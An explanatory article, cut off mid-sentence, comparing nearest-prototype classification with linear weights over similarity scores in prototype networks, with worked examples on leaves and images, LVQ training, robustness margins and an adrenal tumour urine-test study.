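# Why winner-takes-all prototype rules are easier to interpret than linear weights over similarity scores

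## Prototypes, similarity scores and two ways to reach a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a bird photograph to a species or a chest scan to a diagnosis. A prototype-based classifier stores a set of points, called prototypes, computes how close a new input is to each one, and uses those numbers to choose a class. Researchers have long considered such classifiers relatively easy to understand because a prototype is often a training example, or part of one, that a person can look at.

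Prototype networks turn closeness scores into a class in two main ways. The nearest-prototype rule, or winner-takes-all, gives the input the class of the single closest prototype. A linear output layer instead computes a total for each class by multiplying every closeness score by a learned weight and adding the products. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, argued that people can interpret the nearest-prototype rule and that a linear output layer with unconstrained weights undermines interpretability. If they are right, the problem is widespread, because almost all the prototype networks they reviewed from 2018 onwards end in a weighted sum of some kind.

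### From an image to similarity scores

A two-by-two image has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so we can write it row by row as a list of four numbers. Suppose there are two classes, "column" for images with a bright left column and "row" for images with a bright top row, and each class has one prototype. A new image x has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1.

| Prototype | Class | Pixels | Distance to x | Similarity score |
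|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | column | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.905 |
| p₂ | row | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.14 | 0.273 |

The distance $d$ between an image and a prototype is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. That sum is 0.10 for p₁ and 1.30 for p₂. A similarity score converts the distance into a number that rises as the input gets closer to the prototype. The table uses a common choice, $s = e^{-d^2}$, which equals 1 when the input and prototype are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

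Pixel-by-pixel comparison works well for bars on a tiny grid but badly for photographs, because moving a bird slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel even though the species is the same. It also takes a lot of storage. Saralajew and colleagues report that one full-size prototype per class for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, requires storing 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million for ResNet50, a widely used neural network.

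Deep prototype networks therefore put a neural network in front. The network turns the image into one or more vectors, lists of numbers that it has learned to produce during training, and the comparison with the prototypes takes place among those vectors, in what researchers call the latent space. A prototype-based classifier without such a network is "shallow". Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, write the whole path in one line:

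$$\hat{y} = g\big(S(f(x), \mathcal{P})\big)$$

Here f is the neural network, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prototypes, S is the comparison, and g turns the comparisons into a prediction. In a shallow model, f leaves x unchanged, so S compares x itself with the prototypes.

ProtoPNet, the network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built to recognise 200 species of birds, shows the path at full size. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, and comes out as a grid of seven by seven vectors, each of which stands for a patch of the picture. A prototype is a single vector of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance $d^2$ from the prototype to each of the 49 patch vectors, converts each one into a similarity score by the formula

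$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

with ε a very small constant, and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. That one number measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the picture. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Run backwards through the formula, with ε neglected, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Scores of this type have no ceiling at 1, unlike those in the four-pixel example; the ceiling is log(1/ε), which a small ε makes high. With ten prototypes per species, each photograph yields 2,000 scores.

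### From similarity scores to a class

Everything so far is common ground between the two families. They part at g. The nearest-prototype rule is

$$\hat{c}(x) = \operatorname{class}(p_{k^*}), \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k d(x, p_k)$$

The rule finds the prototype k with the smallest distance to x and returns its class. For the four-pixel image, the nearest prototype is p₁, so the rule returns "column". If every prototype uses the same similarity function, the nearest prototype also has the highest score, so the rule can use either distances or scores. The rule has no parameters of its own, so there is nothing left to learn once the prototypes, their class labels and the distance are set.

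A linear output layer computes a class score for each class c,

$$z_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k(x)$$

and predicts the class with the highest total. The number $w_{ck}$ is an output weight: it sets how much the similarity score of prototype k counts for class c. The product $w_{ck} s_k$ is that prototype's contribution to the class score. Suppose that in the small example each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, the values from which Chen and colleagues start ProtoPNet's training. The class score for "column" is then 0.905 − 0.5 × 0.273, about 0.77, and the score for "row" is 0.273 − 0.5 × 0.905, about −0.18. The answer is again "column".

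The linear layer has one weight for each pair of class and prototype. That is four weights in the example and 400,000 in a ProtoPNet with 200 species and 2,000 prototypes. Training can set these weights to any values that reduce the error, unless the designer constrains them.

### Where the two rules came from

The nearest-prototype rule entered this debate through learning vector quantization (LVQ), a family of methods that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s. Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992) give the decision as the formula above in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual for their software, but call the prototypes "codebook vectors". In the basic version, LVQ1, the program takes a training example and finds the nearest prototype. It moves that prototype a small step towards the example if the two share a class, and a small step away if they do not. All other prototypes stay where they are.

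The result divides the input space into cells, one around each prototype, with borders halfway between neighbouring prototypes. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, call the method particularly intuitive because it works with class representatives and regions, usually in the input space itself. They also note that LVQ prototypes are typical members of their classes, whereas support vector machines, a rival method, store extreme cases from near the class borders.

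The weighted sum has a different origin. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, wanted to fit a smooth surface to data points in many dimensions. Their network, later called a radial basis function (RBF) network, computes the distance from the input to each of a set of centres and applies a fixed function to each distance. Each output is a weighted sum of the results, plus an optional constant. They recommended the design because it is easy to fit. When the centres are fixed, the outputs are linear in the weights, so least squares finds the best weights directly, whereas the multilayer networks of the time relied on a step-by-step search that could stop at a poor solution. Broomhead and Lowe did not list readability as an advantage. The centres are prototypes in the broad sense of stored points for comparison, but they have no class labels,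 and only the weights connect them to classes.

ProtoPNet combined the two approaches. Its prototypes belong to classes, as in LVQ, and its decision is a weighted sum, as in an RBF network. Saralajew and colleagues trace the combination of a deep network with an RBF output to LeNet5 (1998), which they count as the first deep prototype network. Later designers, however, started from ProtoPNet, changing it mostly in small steps and keeping the weighted sum. The network in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026), for example, still concatenates the highest similarity for each prototype and feeds the result to a linear classifier.

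### What "interpretable" and "faithful" mean in this debate

Saralajew and colleagues use the definition from Christoph Molnar's textbook that a model is interpretable if humans can understand its behaviour and predictions. The chapter *Interpretability* in an online version of the textbook defines interpretability more specifically in two ways, as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A model can be interpretable in the second sense but not the first, since someone may learn from long experience to guess its output without knowing what produces it.

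None of this measures interpretability. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition because it depends on the domain. *No silver bullet*, which approaches the subject from formal logic, describes interpretability as subjective and a rigorous, widely accepted definition as unlikely. The argument about decision rules therefore has to rely on an informal idea of what a person can follow, which causes part of the disagreement.

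An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses roughly this definition and argues for keeping faithfulness separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to a person. Rudin's case for interpretable models also depends on faithfulness. A second model that only imitates a black box may reach the same outputs by a different route, whereas an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which matches what the model computes.

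Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a stricter test and call an explanation method faithful only if it satisfies a list of axioms. Completeness requires that, when an explanation compares two inputs, the shares it assigns to their features add up to the difference between the model's outputs. Another axiom requires a share of zero for any feature that does not affect the prediction. A linear function satisfies all the axioms with respect to its inputs. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a linear layer's decision is faithful with respect to the distances it receives, although ProtoPNet breaks the linearity by applying a logarithm to the distances before the layer.

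This result means that faithfulness alone is not a reason to prefer either rule. "The nearest prototype was p₁, at distance 0.32" faithfully describes a nearest-prototype decision, and the full list of weights and similarity scores does the same for a linear layer's decision. The disagreement is about whether a person who has the full list understands why the input received its class, and about what happens when someone shortens the list to the few most similar prototypes.

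### The claim

Saralajew and colleagues, who work at NEC Laboratories Europe and the University of Applied Sciences Mittweida, begin from shallow prototype models such as LVQ and give three reasons why people can read them. The prototypes lie in the space of the inputs, or map easily back to it, so a person can inspect them as examples of their class. The distance follows an equation that a person can understand, so the differences between an input and a prototype are open to view. And the rule that turns distances into a class is itself intelligible, with winner-takes-all as their example. The general thought was not new. One of the four, Thomas Villmann, had already credited LVQ with an easy geometric interpretation in Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden (2017), in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?*

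The 2024 paper adds a comparison with RBF networks. Like LVQ, a shallow RBF network keeps its centres in the input space and measures distances to them. Saralajew and colleagues find two differences from LVQ. The centres have no class, and a linear predictor replaces winner-takes-all. They regard the missing class labels as harmless but think the linear predictor makes the network harder to interpret. If nothing constrains the weights, the class scores have no bounds and no common scale, so it is unclear what a high score or a high weight means. A large weight can also make a distant prototype contribute more than a near one, in which case the most similar prototypes no longer determine the class. They suggest that this is why hardly anyone has used RBF networks for interpretable machine learning.

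Deep networks of the ProtoPNet type have the same problem and a second one. They measure distances in a latent space produced by a neural network, and nobody can say in plain terms why two images end up close together there. Saralajew and colleagues consider it misleading to call such a network interpretable. They would call it at most "partially interpretable", and only when the final step is well designed.

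Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite verdict on the same layer. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on networks that compare parts of an input with prototypes, they write that ProtoPNet is regarded as interpretable partly because its decision layer is a simple linear model and "easy to analyze". They liken it to a scoring sheet, on which positive points for each resemblance add up to a total. This comparison relies on their description of ProtoPNet's weights as constrained to be positive, which does not fit the initial value of −0.5 that Chen and colleagues use. Le and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. They think that depends on how its designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them. Validation is rare among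 the 101 medical imaging papers that they analysed closely. Of these, 26 offer explanations by explicit parts or cases, and four test whether the explanations are faithful.

Saralajew and colleagues object to unconstrained weights, not to weighted sums in general. The classifier they propose as a remedy still adds up weighted similarity scores, but it derives the weights from probabilities.

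## How the nearest-prototype rule decides and explains itself

The easiest way to judge whether a person can read the nearest-prototype rule is to work through a small example by hand. Suppose a classifier assigns leaves to three species, A, B and C, using their length and width in centimetres. It stores four prototypes. A new leaf, x, is 6 cm long and 4 cm wide.

| Prototype | Species | Length | Width | Distance to x |
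|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 5 | √(0² + 1²) = 1 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 4 | √(2² + 0²) = 2 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 4 | √(3² + 0²) = 3 |
| 4 | C | 10 | 1 | √(4² + 3²) = 5 |

Prototype 1 has the smallest distance, so the rule returns species A. The explanation a person receives could read:

> The answer is species A because the stored leaf most like this one, prototype 1, is an A leaf that is the same length and 1 cm wider. The closest leaf of any other species is prototype 3, a B leaf that is the same width and 3 cm longer.

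The statement about prototype 1 is enough to determine the class. Prototype 3 is the runner-up, meaning the nearest prototype of a different class, so the statement about it shows the reader how close the decision was. Prototype 2 is nearer than prototype 3, but it is also an A leaf, so it could not have changed the answer. Prototype 4 matters only because it is farther away than prototype 1. All the values are in centimetres, so a reader can check them with a ruler.

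The explanation depends on the distance the designer chose. Euclidean distance treats a centimetre of length and a centimetre of width alike. If width counted three times as much, the four distances would be 3, 2, 3 and about 9.8. The answer would still be A, but the reason would now be prototype 2.

### How training places the prototypes

An explanation of this kind is only as good as the prototypes it refers to. LVQ1 moves one prototype per training example. Kohonen's later version, LVQ2.1, moves two if the example lies in a narrow window around the border between them. It pulls the nearest prototype of the correct class towards the example and pushes the nearest prototype of a wrong class away. In *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995), Sato and Yamada showed that this procedure makes the prototypes drift apart without limit, and proposed a replacement, GLVQ, that has since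 become the standard form of the method.

GLVQ starts from a single number for each training example, the relative distance difference

$$\mu(x) = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

where $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The number lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the rule classifies the example correctly. Sato and Yamada use squared distances. If the leaf above really is an A leaf, then $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 9$, so μ = −0.8. If it is really a B leaf, the two distances swap places and μ = +0.8.

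Training minimises the sum of f(μ) over all examples, where f is an increasing function. Following the slope of this sum downhill gives two movements for each example, with α a small step size and f′ the slope of f:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \alpha f' \frac{d_2}{(d_1+d_2)^2}(x - w_1), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \alpha f' \frac{d_1}{(d_1+d_2)^2}(x - w_2)$$

GLVQ moves the correct prototype $w_1$ towards the example and the wrong one, $w_2$, away from it, as LVQ2.1 does, but the step sizes differ. In LVQ2.1 each step is proportional to the prototype's own distance from the example, so the wrong prototype, which is usually farther away, moves more than the correct one, and over many examples the push outweighs the pull. The fractions in the GLVQ formulas make the correct prototype move more instead. For the leaf, the pull on prototype 1 is three times as strong as the push on prototype 3. Sato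 and Yamada tested this reasoning on a two-class problem with one prototype per class. The distance between the prototypes settled when the pull was stronger and kept growing when it was not.

Sato and Yamada chose an S-shaped curve for f. It is steepest at μ = 0, where the two distances are equal, and they narrowed the steep part as training went on, so late in training almost only the examples near a border still move the prototypes. On printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes and one prototype per class, GLVQ misclassified 0.05% of the test characters, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1.

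Pushing prototypes away from other classes can make them harder to interpret, because they may no longer lie among the examples of their own class. Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati (2020), in *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks*, trained several versions of LVQ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with six prototypes per digit. The LVQ1 prototypes looked like digits and gave 90.78% accuracy. LVQ2.1 reached 94.04%, but its prototypes did not resemble the images assigned to them, and some of their pixels had negative brightness, which no image has. Nova and Estévez's description of LVQ prototypes as typical members of their classes therefore fits LVQ1 better than LVQ2.1. The comparison did not include GLVQ.

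### How far an input can move before its class changes

The two distances in the explanation, 1 to the winner and 3 to the runner-up, also give a guarantee. Call them a and b. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, a move of length δ. The triangle inequality, which holds that a direct route is never longer than a detour, limits what the move can do to each distance:

$$d(x', w^*) \le a + \delta, \qquad d(x', w) \ge b - \delta$$

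Here w* is the old winner and w is any prototype of another class. As long as a + δ is smaller than b − δ, the old winner is still closer than every prototype of every other class. Rearranging gives

$$\delta < \frac{b - a}{2}$$

A change smaller than half the gap cannot alter the class. For the leaf, half the gap is 1 cm, so a leaf 0.7 cm longer and 0.7 cm wider, which is 0.99 cm away, must still be an A. But such a change can alter which prototype explains the class. If the leaf were 0.9 cm shorter, it would still be an A, but its nearest prototype would be prototype 2, at 1.1 cm, instead of prototype 1, at 1.35 cm.

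In 2002, Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues defined the half-gap in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* as the distance that the prototypes, rather than the input, can move without changing an example's label. They called it the hypothesis margin. They preferred it to the distance from the input to the border, which is hard to compute and can jump when a prototype shifts slightly, and they proved that the half-gap never exceeds that distance. In 2020, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann used this result in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* to build a certificate against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the class. Once the distances are known, computing the certificate takes one more arithmetic operation.

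Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that the proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it also applies to distances between objects that are not lists of numbers. Squared distance, which GLVQ uses in training, does not satisfy that inequality. For the leaf, half the gap between the squared distances would be 4, but a much smaller change is enough to get it classified as B. The guarantee therefore requires taking the square roots first.

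For Euclidean distance, the border between two prototypes is flat, and Voráček and Hein use the exact distance from the input to it:

$$\frac{b^2 - a^2}{2\,\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert}$$

with $w_1$ the winner and $w_2$ the runner-up. For the leaf this is 8 divided by 2√10, or about 1.26 cm. The half-gap of 1 cm was therefore slightly cautious; the two figures agree only when the input lies on the straight line between the two prototypes. The exact figure comes with a concrete case. The nearest leaf on the border is 7.2 cm long and 3.6 cm wide, so a reader can learn what would have had to be different for the answer to be B.

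On real data, the half-gap can be only slightly too cautious. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann trained GLVQ on MNIST with 128 prototypes per digit and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the model misclassified 16.4% of the test images, including those it already got wrong. The half-gap could not rule out an error for 20.6%. That leaves about 4% of the images for which the attack found no error but the half-gap could not rule one out.

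The guarantee concerns distances in the space where the prototypes are. If a neural network first turns the image into a vector, a tiny change to the pixels can become a large move in the latent space, so the half-gap there does not by itself protect the image. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the network never stretches a distance from the input x by more than a factor L, a half-gap of ε in the latent space protects the input against changes up to ε/L. They then trained networks with a penalty for stretching, but 25% of the pairs of nearby points they sampled on MNIST still exceeded the limit, as did 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They therefore present their robustness as measured, not guaranteed. The measurements favour the nearest-prototype rule on MNIST, the simplest dataset. With an ordinary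 network, an attacker had to change an MNIST image by 1.57 on average to alter the class under GLVQ, compared with 0.91 under a linear layer on the same latent vectors.

### A urine test for adrenal tumours

Saralajew and colleagues (2024) argued that people can interpret shallow prototype models, and their one example application was a test for cancer of the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and produce hormones. About 5% of CT and MRI scans reveal an unexpected lump there. Most of these lumps are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which doctors can cure only if they find and remove them early. In the EURINE-ACT study, published as *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested whether steroid hormones in urine could tell the two apart.

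A laboratory measured 15 steroid products in each participant's 24-hour urine sample. A version of LVQ, trained on data from 139 earlier patients, 40 of them with carcinoma, compared the 15 numbers with prototypes for carcinoma and for adenoma. For the trial, 21 centres recruited 2,169 new patients. Bancos and colleagues removed 101 because seven centres had favoured suspicious-looking tumours, and another 51 because their samples were lost. That left 2,017 participants, of whom 98 had carcinoma. The laboratory did not know the diagnoses, and the treating centres did not receive the urine results.

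| Risk group from the urine test | Carcinoma | Other masses | Share with carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Low | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

Among the 106 patients who had a large tumour, a suspicious scan and a high-risk urine result, 81 (76.4%) had carcinoma, compared with 19.7% of the patients with a tumour of 4 cm or more.

The table's three rows show that the final rule was not purely nearest-prototype. With two classes, a nearest-prototype rule has one border, where the distances to the nearest prototype of each class are equal. Bancos and colleagues instead computed a score from the distances and cut it at two points. They chose the cuts according to how much risk they were prepared to accept, so that the probability of carcinoma would exceed 65% in the high-risk group and stay below 10% in the low-risk group. Among the new patients,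 only 34.6% of the high-risk group had carcinoma. One likely reason is that carcinoma was much rarer among these patients than in the training data.

What a clinician can read from such a model is, first of all, a typical steroid profile for each diagnosis, in the same quantities that the laboratory reports. The distance is less simple than the one for leaves. The test used generalised matrix LVQ, in which training also learns a matrix Q and measures distance as

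$$d(x, w) = \lVert Q(x - w) \rVert$$

or its square. As Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, explain, the matrix takes account of how important each feature is and how features vary together. It does for the steroids what counting width three times did for the leaves, except that training chooses the factors and can also mix one steroid with another.

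A specialist can compare the importance of each steroid with biology. The review *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* summarises an earlier study of 45 carcinomas and 102 adenomas, in which nine of 32 steroids were higher in carcinoma and three of them, THS, 5-PT and 5-PD, separated the tumours best. Another review, *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?*, explains that this is likely because carcinoma cells lose some normal enzyme function, so they do not finish making the hormones and the precursors build up. THS is a breakdown product of one such precursor. The same review notes that the earlier study included cancers that had already spread, which doctors do not find hard to diagnose.

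EURINE-ACT is good evidence that a prototype model can be accurate on a real medical problem, but weaker evidence that clinicians understand one, because nobody at the centres saw the results or the prototypes while treating the patients. The study also shows a limit of any rule that compares an input with a fixed list of classes. The model had no prototype for other malignant tumours, which 65 participants had. It put seven of these participants in the high-risk group, 28 in the moderate-risk group and 30 in the low-risk group.

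The learned matrix also weakens the guarantee from the half-gap. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that matrix LVQ is vulnerable to small changes in the input, while plain GLVQ is robust. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann explained that the two findings are compatible because the guarantee holds for the learned distance, which magnifies small changes to heavily weighted measurements.

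### The objection that the rule is itself linear

If the complaint about prototype networks is that they end in a linear layer, a mathematician can reply that the nearest-prototype rule is linear as well. Take squared Euclidean distance and one prototype $w_c$ for each class, and expand the square:

$$\lVert x - w_c\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,w_c\cdot x + \lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class and cannot affect which distance is smallest. Dropping it, and dividing the rest by −2, leaves a score for which the highest value wins:

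$$w_c\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

This score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, which makes the rule an ordinary linear classifier whose weights are the prototype's coordinates. With only prototypes 1, 3 and 4, the leaf scores 25.5 for A, 21.5 for B and 13.5 for C, so A still wins.

The conversion also works backwards. Start from any linear classifier, with weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class, and use the weights as the centres. Give each centre one extra coordinate $q_c$, and give every input a zero in that position. Choose

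$$q_c^2 = M - \lVert w_c\rVert^2 - 2b_c$$

with M large enough that no right-hand side is negative. The squared distance from x to centre c is then

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,w_c\cdot x + \lVert w_c\rVert^2 + q_c^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + M - 2\,(w_c\cdot x + b_c)$$

so the nearest centre belongs to the class with the highest linear score. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues prove the equivalence in both directions, and for several centres per class, provided the linear classifier also takes the best of several scores for each class.

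Any linear classifier can be rewritten as a nearest-prototype rule, so that form alone does not make a classifier readable. Readability depends largely on whether a person can recognise the centres, which Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues tested on MNIST. Their linear classifier, with six units per digit, was 96.51% accurate. They converted it into centres, which they could still scale by one common factor and shift by one common vector. They chose the factor and vector that brought the centres as close as possible to the images assigned to them. The centres looked slightly more like digits than the raw weights had, but still nothing like typical ones. When the researchers removed the centres' extra coordinate, because images have no such coordinate, accuracy fell to 89.12%. Further training without it raised accuracy to 96.70% but made the centres look much worse.

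They attribute the problem to the pushing and pulling described above. Training adds images of the right class to a centre and subtracts images of the wrong ones, so the centre becomes a difference between two pictures. They therefore store the two pictures separately, as a positive and a negative prototype for each unit, and score the unit by the difference between its two squared distances. Accuracy was 96.95%, and both prototypes looked like digits. Surprisingly, a unit's negative prototype looked like the digit the unit stands for, although it was built only from images of other digits. Those images resembled the unit's digit closely enough to cause mistakes. Storing the pictures separately makes them readable but changes the rule, because the unit with the largest difference between its two distances now wins, even if the prototype nearest to the input belongs to another unit.

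The two classifiers pick the same winner, but they do not give the reader the same information, because the linear score drops ‖x‖², which is needed to recover the actual distance. For example, a leaf 30 cm long and 20 cm wide is nearest to prototype 3, so the rule returns B. But the distance is more than 26 cm, which suggests that the leaf belongs to none of the three species. The linear score for B, by contrast, is 301.5, far above the 25.5 with which the ordinary leaf won. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues make the general point that an input of no known class is unlikely to fall near a prototype but can lie far from a linear border.

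Finally, the objection mixes two senses of "linear". The output layer that Saralajew and colleagues criticise is linear in the similarity scores, but those scores are nonlinear functions of the input.

| Classifier | As a function of the input | As a function of the similarity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype, one per class, Euclidean | Linear scores, highest wins | Picks the highest score |
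| Nearest prototype, several per class, Euclidean | Best of several linear scores per class | Picks the highest score |
| Ordinary linear classifier | Linear scores, highest wins | Uses none |
| Linear output layer on $e^{-d^2}$ | Curved | Weighted sum |

In the expanded nearest-prototype rule, the weight on leaf length for species B is 9 because the stored B leaf is 9 cm long, so changing the weight means changing the prototype. By contrast, training can change a weight on a similarity score without changing the prototype or its distance from the input. The objection to linear output layers is about these separately trained weights, so it still holds even though the nearest-prototype rule is equivalent to a linear classifier.

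### Ties, crowds and unequal scales

When prototypes of two classes are equally near, the rule has no answer. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann exclude such inputs by assumption. Exact ties are rare with real measurements, but near-ties are not, and reporting only that prototype 1 was nearest hides them. For example, a leaf of 7.2 by 3.6 cm lies on the border between A and B, so a difference of a hundredth of a centimetre decides its species. Reporting the runner-up's distance as well reveals the problem, and a designer can also make the rule reject such inputs. Sato and Yamada found that if their character reader rejected every input with μ at or above −0.02, it made no errors on the rest and rejected only 0.08%, or about five characters out of 6,500. They applied the threshold to the same test characters on which they reported the result, so the perfect score probably overstates the method's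 accuracy.

A classifier with many prototypes is harder to predict. The extreme case, as Voráček and Hein note, is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps every training example as a prototype. For MNIST that means 60,000 images. Each decision still has a short explanation, because a person can look at the one nearest image, but no one can hold 60,000 images in mind and foresee what the classifier will do with the next digit. Much smaller sets have the same problem. The GLVQ models that Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann trained on MNIST had 128 or 256 prototypes per digit, or 1,280 or 2,560 in all. Crammer and colleagues derived a bound on errors for new inputs that gets worse as the number of prototypes grows, and they conclude that too many can harm accuracy as well. A designer who keeps the set small to make it easier to understand may therefore lose no accuracy.

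The most awkward case arises when each prototype has its own distance scale. The classifier that Saralajew and colleagues proposed in 2024 includes a similarity score of this type,

$$s_k = e^{-d(x, w_k)/\sigma_k}$$

in which $\sigma_k$ sets how quickly similarity to prototype k fades with distance. Suppose the scale is 0.5 cm for prototype 1 and 3 cm for prototype 3. The leaf is 1 cm from prototype 1, which gives a score of $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, and 3 cm from prototype 3, which gives $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. A rule that picks the highest score now returns B, although the A leaf is three times as close.

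The different scales also change the shape of the regions. With a common scale, a flat border runs halfway between the two prototypes. With these scales, prototype 1 wins only inside a small disc around it, and prototype 3 wins everywhere outside that disc, including for leaves on the far side of prototype 1. The half-gap guarantee must also be revised, because a move of 1 cm now changes the two scaled distances by different amounts. A complete explanation would have to give both distances and both scales, and justify counting 3 cm from one leaf as closer than 1 cm from another. There may be a good reason, for instance that B leaves vary more in size than A leaves, but the reader can no longer see it by looking at the leaves. Training can also change the winner by adjusting a scale while every prototype stays in place.

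## What unconstrained output weights do to similarity scores

Output weights can override the nearest prototype, just as separate distance scales can. Saralajew and colleagues' objection to unconstrained weights covers several distinct faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

### When the two rules agree

A linear output layer always returns the same class as the nearest-prototype rule if each class has one prototype, all prototypes share one similarity function, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and the layer has no bias. A bias is a constant added to a class score whatever the input. Under these conditions, each class score equals the similarity score of that class's only prototype, so the class with the nearest prototype has the highest score.

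The values 1 and 0 are not essential. If every prototype has weight u for its own class and v for every other class, the class score is

$$z_c = u\,s_c + v\sum_{k\neq c}s_k = (u-v)\,s_c + v\sum_k s_k$$

The last sum is the same for all classes, so the nearest prototype still wins whenever u is larger than v. With ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the nearest prototype would always win if the network had one prototype per species instead of ten.

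A bias term does the most harm when the input is unfamiliar. If an input is far from every prototype, its similarity scores, such as $e^{-d^2}$, are close to 0, so the class with the largest bias wins even if the input resembles nothing in that class. Chen and colleagues gave ProtoPNet no bias term.

When classes have several prototypes each, the two rules can give different answers even if the weights are 1 and 0. Of the four stored leaves in the earlier example, number 3 is the nearest to a new leaf 7.6 cm long and 4 cm wide. It is a B leaf 1.4 cm away, so the nearest-prototype rule returns B. The linear layer in this example uses the similarity score $s = e^{-d^2/10}$, which falls slowly with distance.

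| Prototype | Species | Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.56 | 0.70 |
| 2 | A | 12.96 | 0.27 |
| 3 | B | 1.96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | C | 14.76 | 0.23 |

Species A has two prototypes whose scores add up to 0.97, which beats B's 0.82. With the steeper function $e^{-d^2}$, A's scores add up to only 0.03, and B wins with 0.14.

A short calculation shows how steep the function must be. Let a be the distance to the nearest prototype, b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, and m the largest number of prototypes in a class. With $s = e^{-d^2/\tau}$, the nearest prototype alone adds $e^{-a^2/\tau}$ to its class, while no rival class can collect more than $m\,e^{-b^2/\tau}$. The two rules must therefore agree if

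$$b^2 - a^2 > \tau \ln m$$

For this leaf, the left side of the condition is 1.6. The right side is 6.9 when τ is 10 and 0.7 when τ is 1. As τ shrinks, the condition holds for almost every input, and the weighted sum behaves like winner-takes-all.

ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls off differently with distance, but several weak matches can also add up to more than one close match. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of its own species, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0015. Ten prototypes of another species, each at a squared distance of 1, would score 0.69 each and 6.9 in total, more than that nearly perfect match contributes on its own.

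Letting several prototypes decide the class together is not obviously a defect. ProtoPNet's prototypes represent parts of birds, and a birdwatcher who recognises the head, the wing and the tail has better grounds for an identification than one who relies on the single best match. But the nearest prototype no longer determines the class, so an explanation has to cover more than that prototype.

### A large weight on a weaker resemblance

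Unequal weights separate the rules even with one prototype per class. Suppose that there are two classes and that each prototype counts only for its own. The less similar prototype, number 2, wins when

$$w_2 s_2 > w_1 s_1, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} > \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Suppose an input's similarity scores are 0.9 for prototype 1 and 0.6 for prototype 2. Let their weights be 8.7 and 14.1, the averages that Saralajew and colleagues report for two species of jay in PIPNet, a prototype network from 2023. Multiplying each score by its weight gives contributions of 7.83 and 8.46. Prototype 2's class wins, even though the input is 1.5 times as similar to prototype 1, because prototype 2's weight is 1.62 times as large.

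For the similarity function $e^{-d^2}$, taking logarithms turns the condition into a statement about distances:

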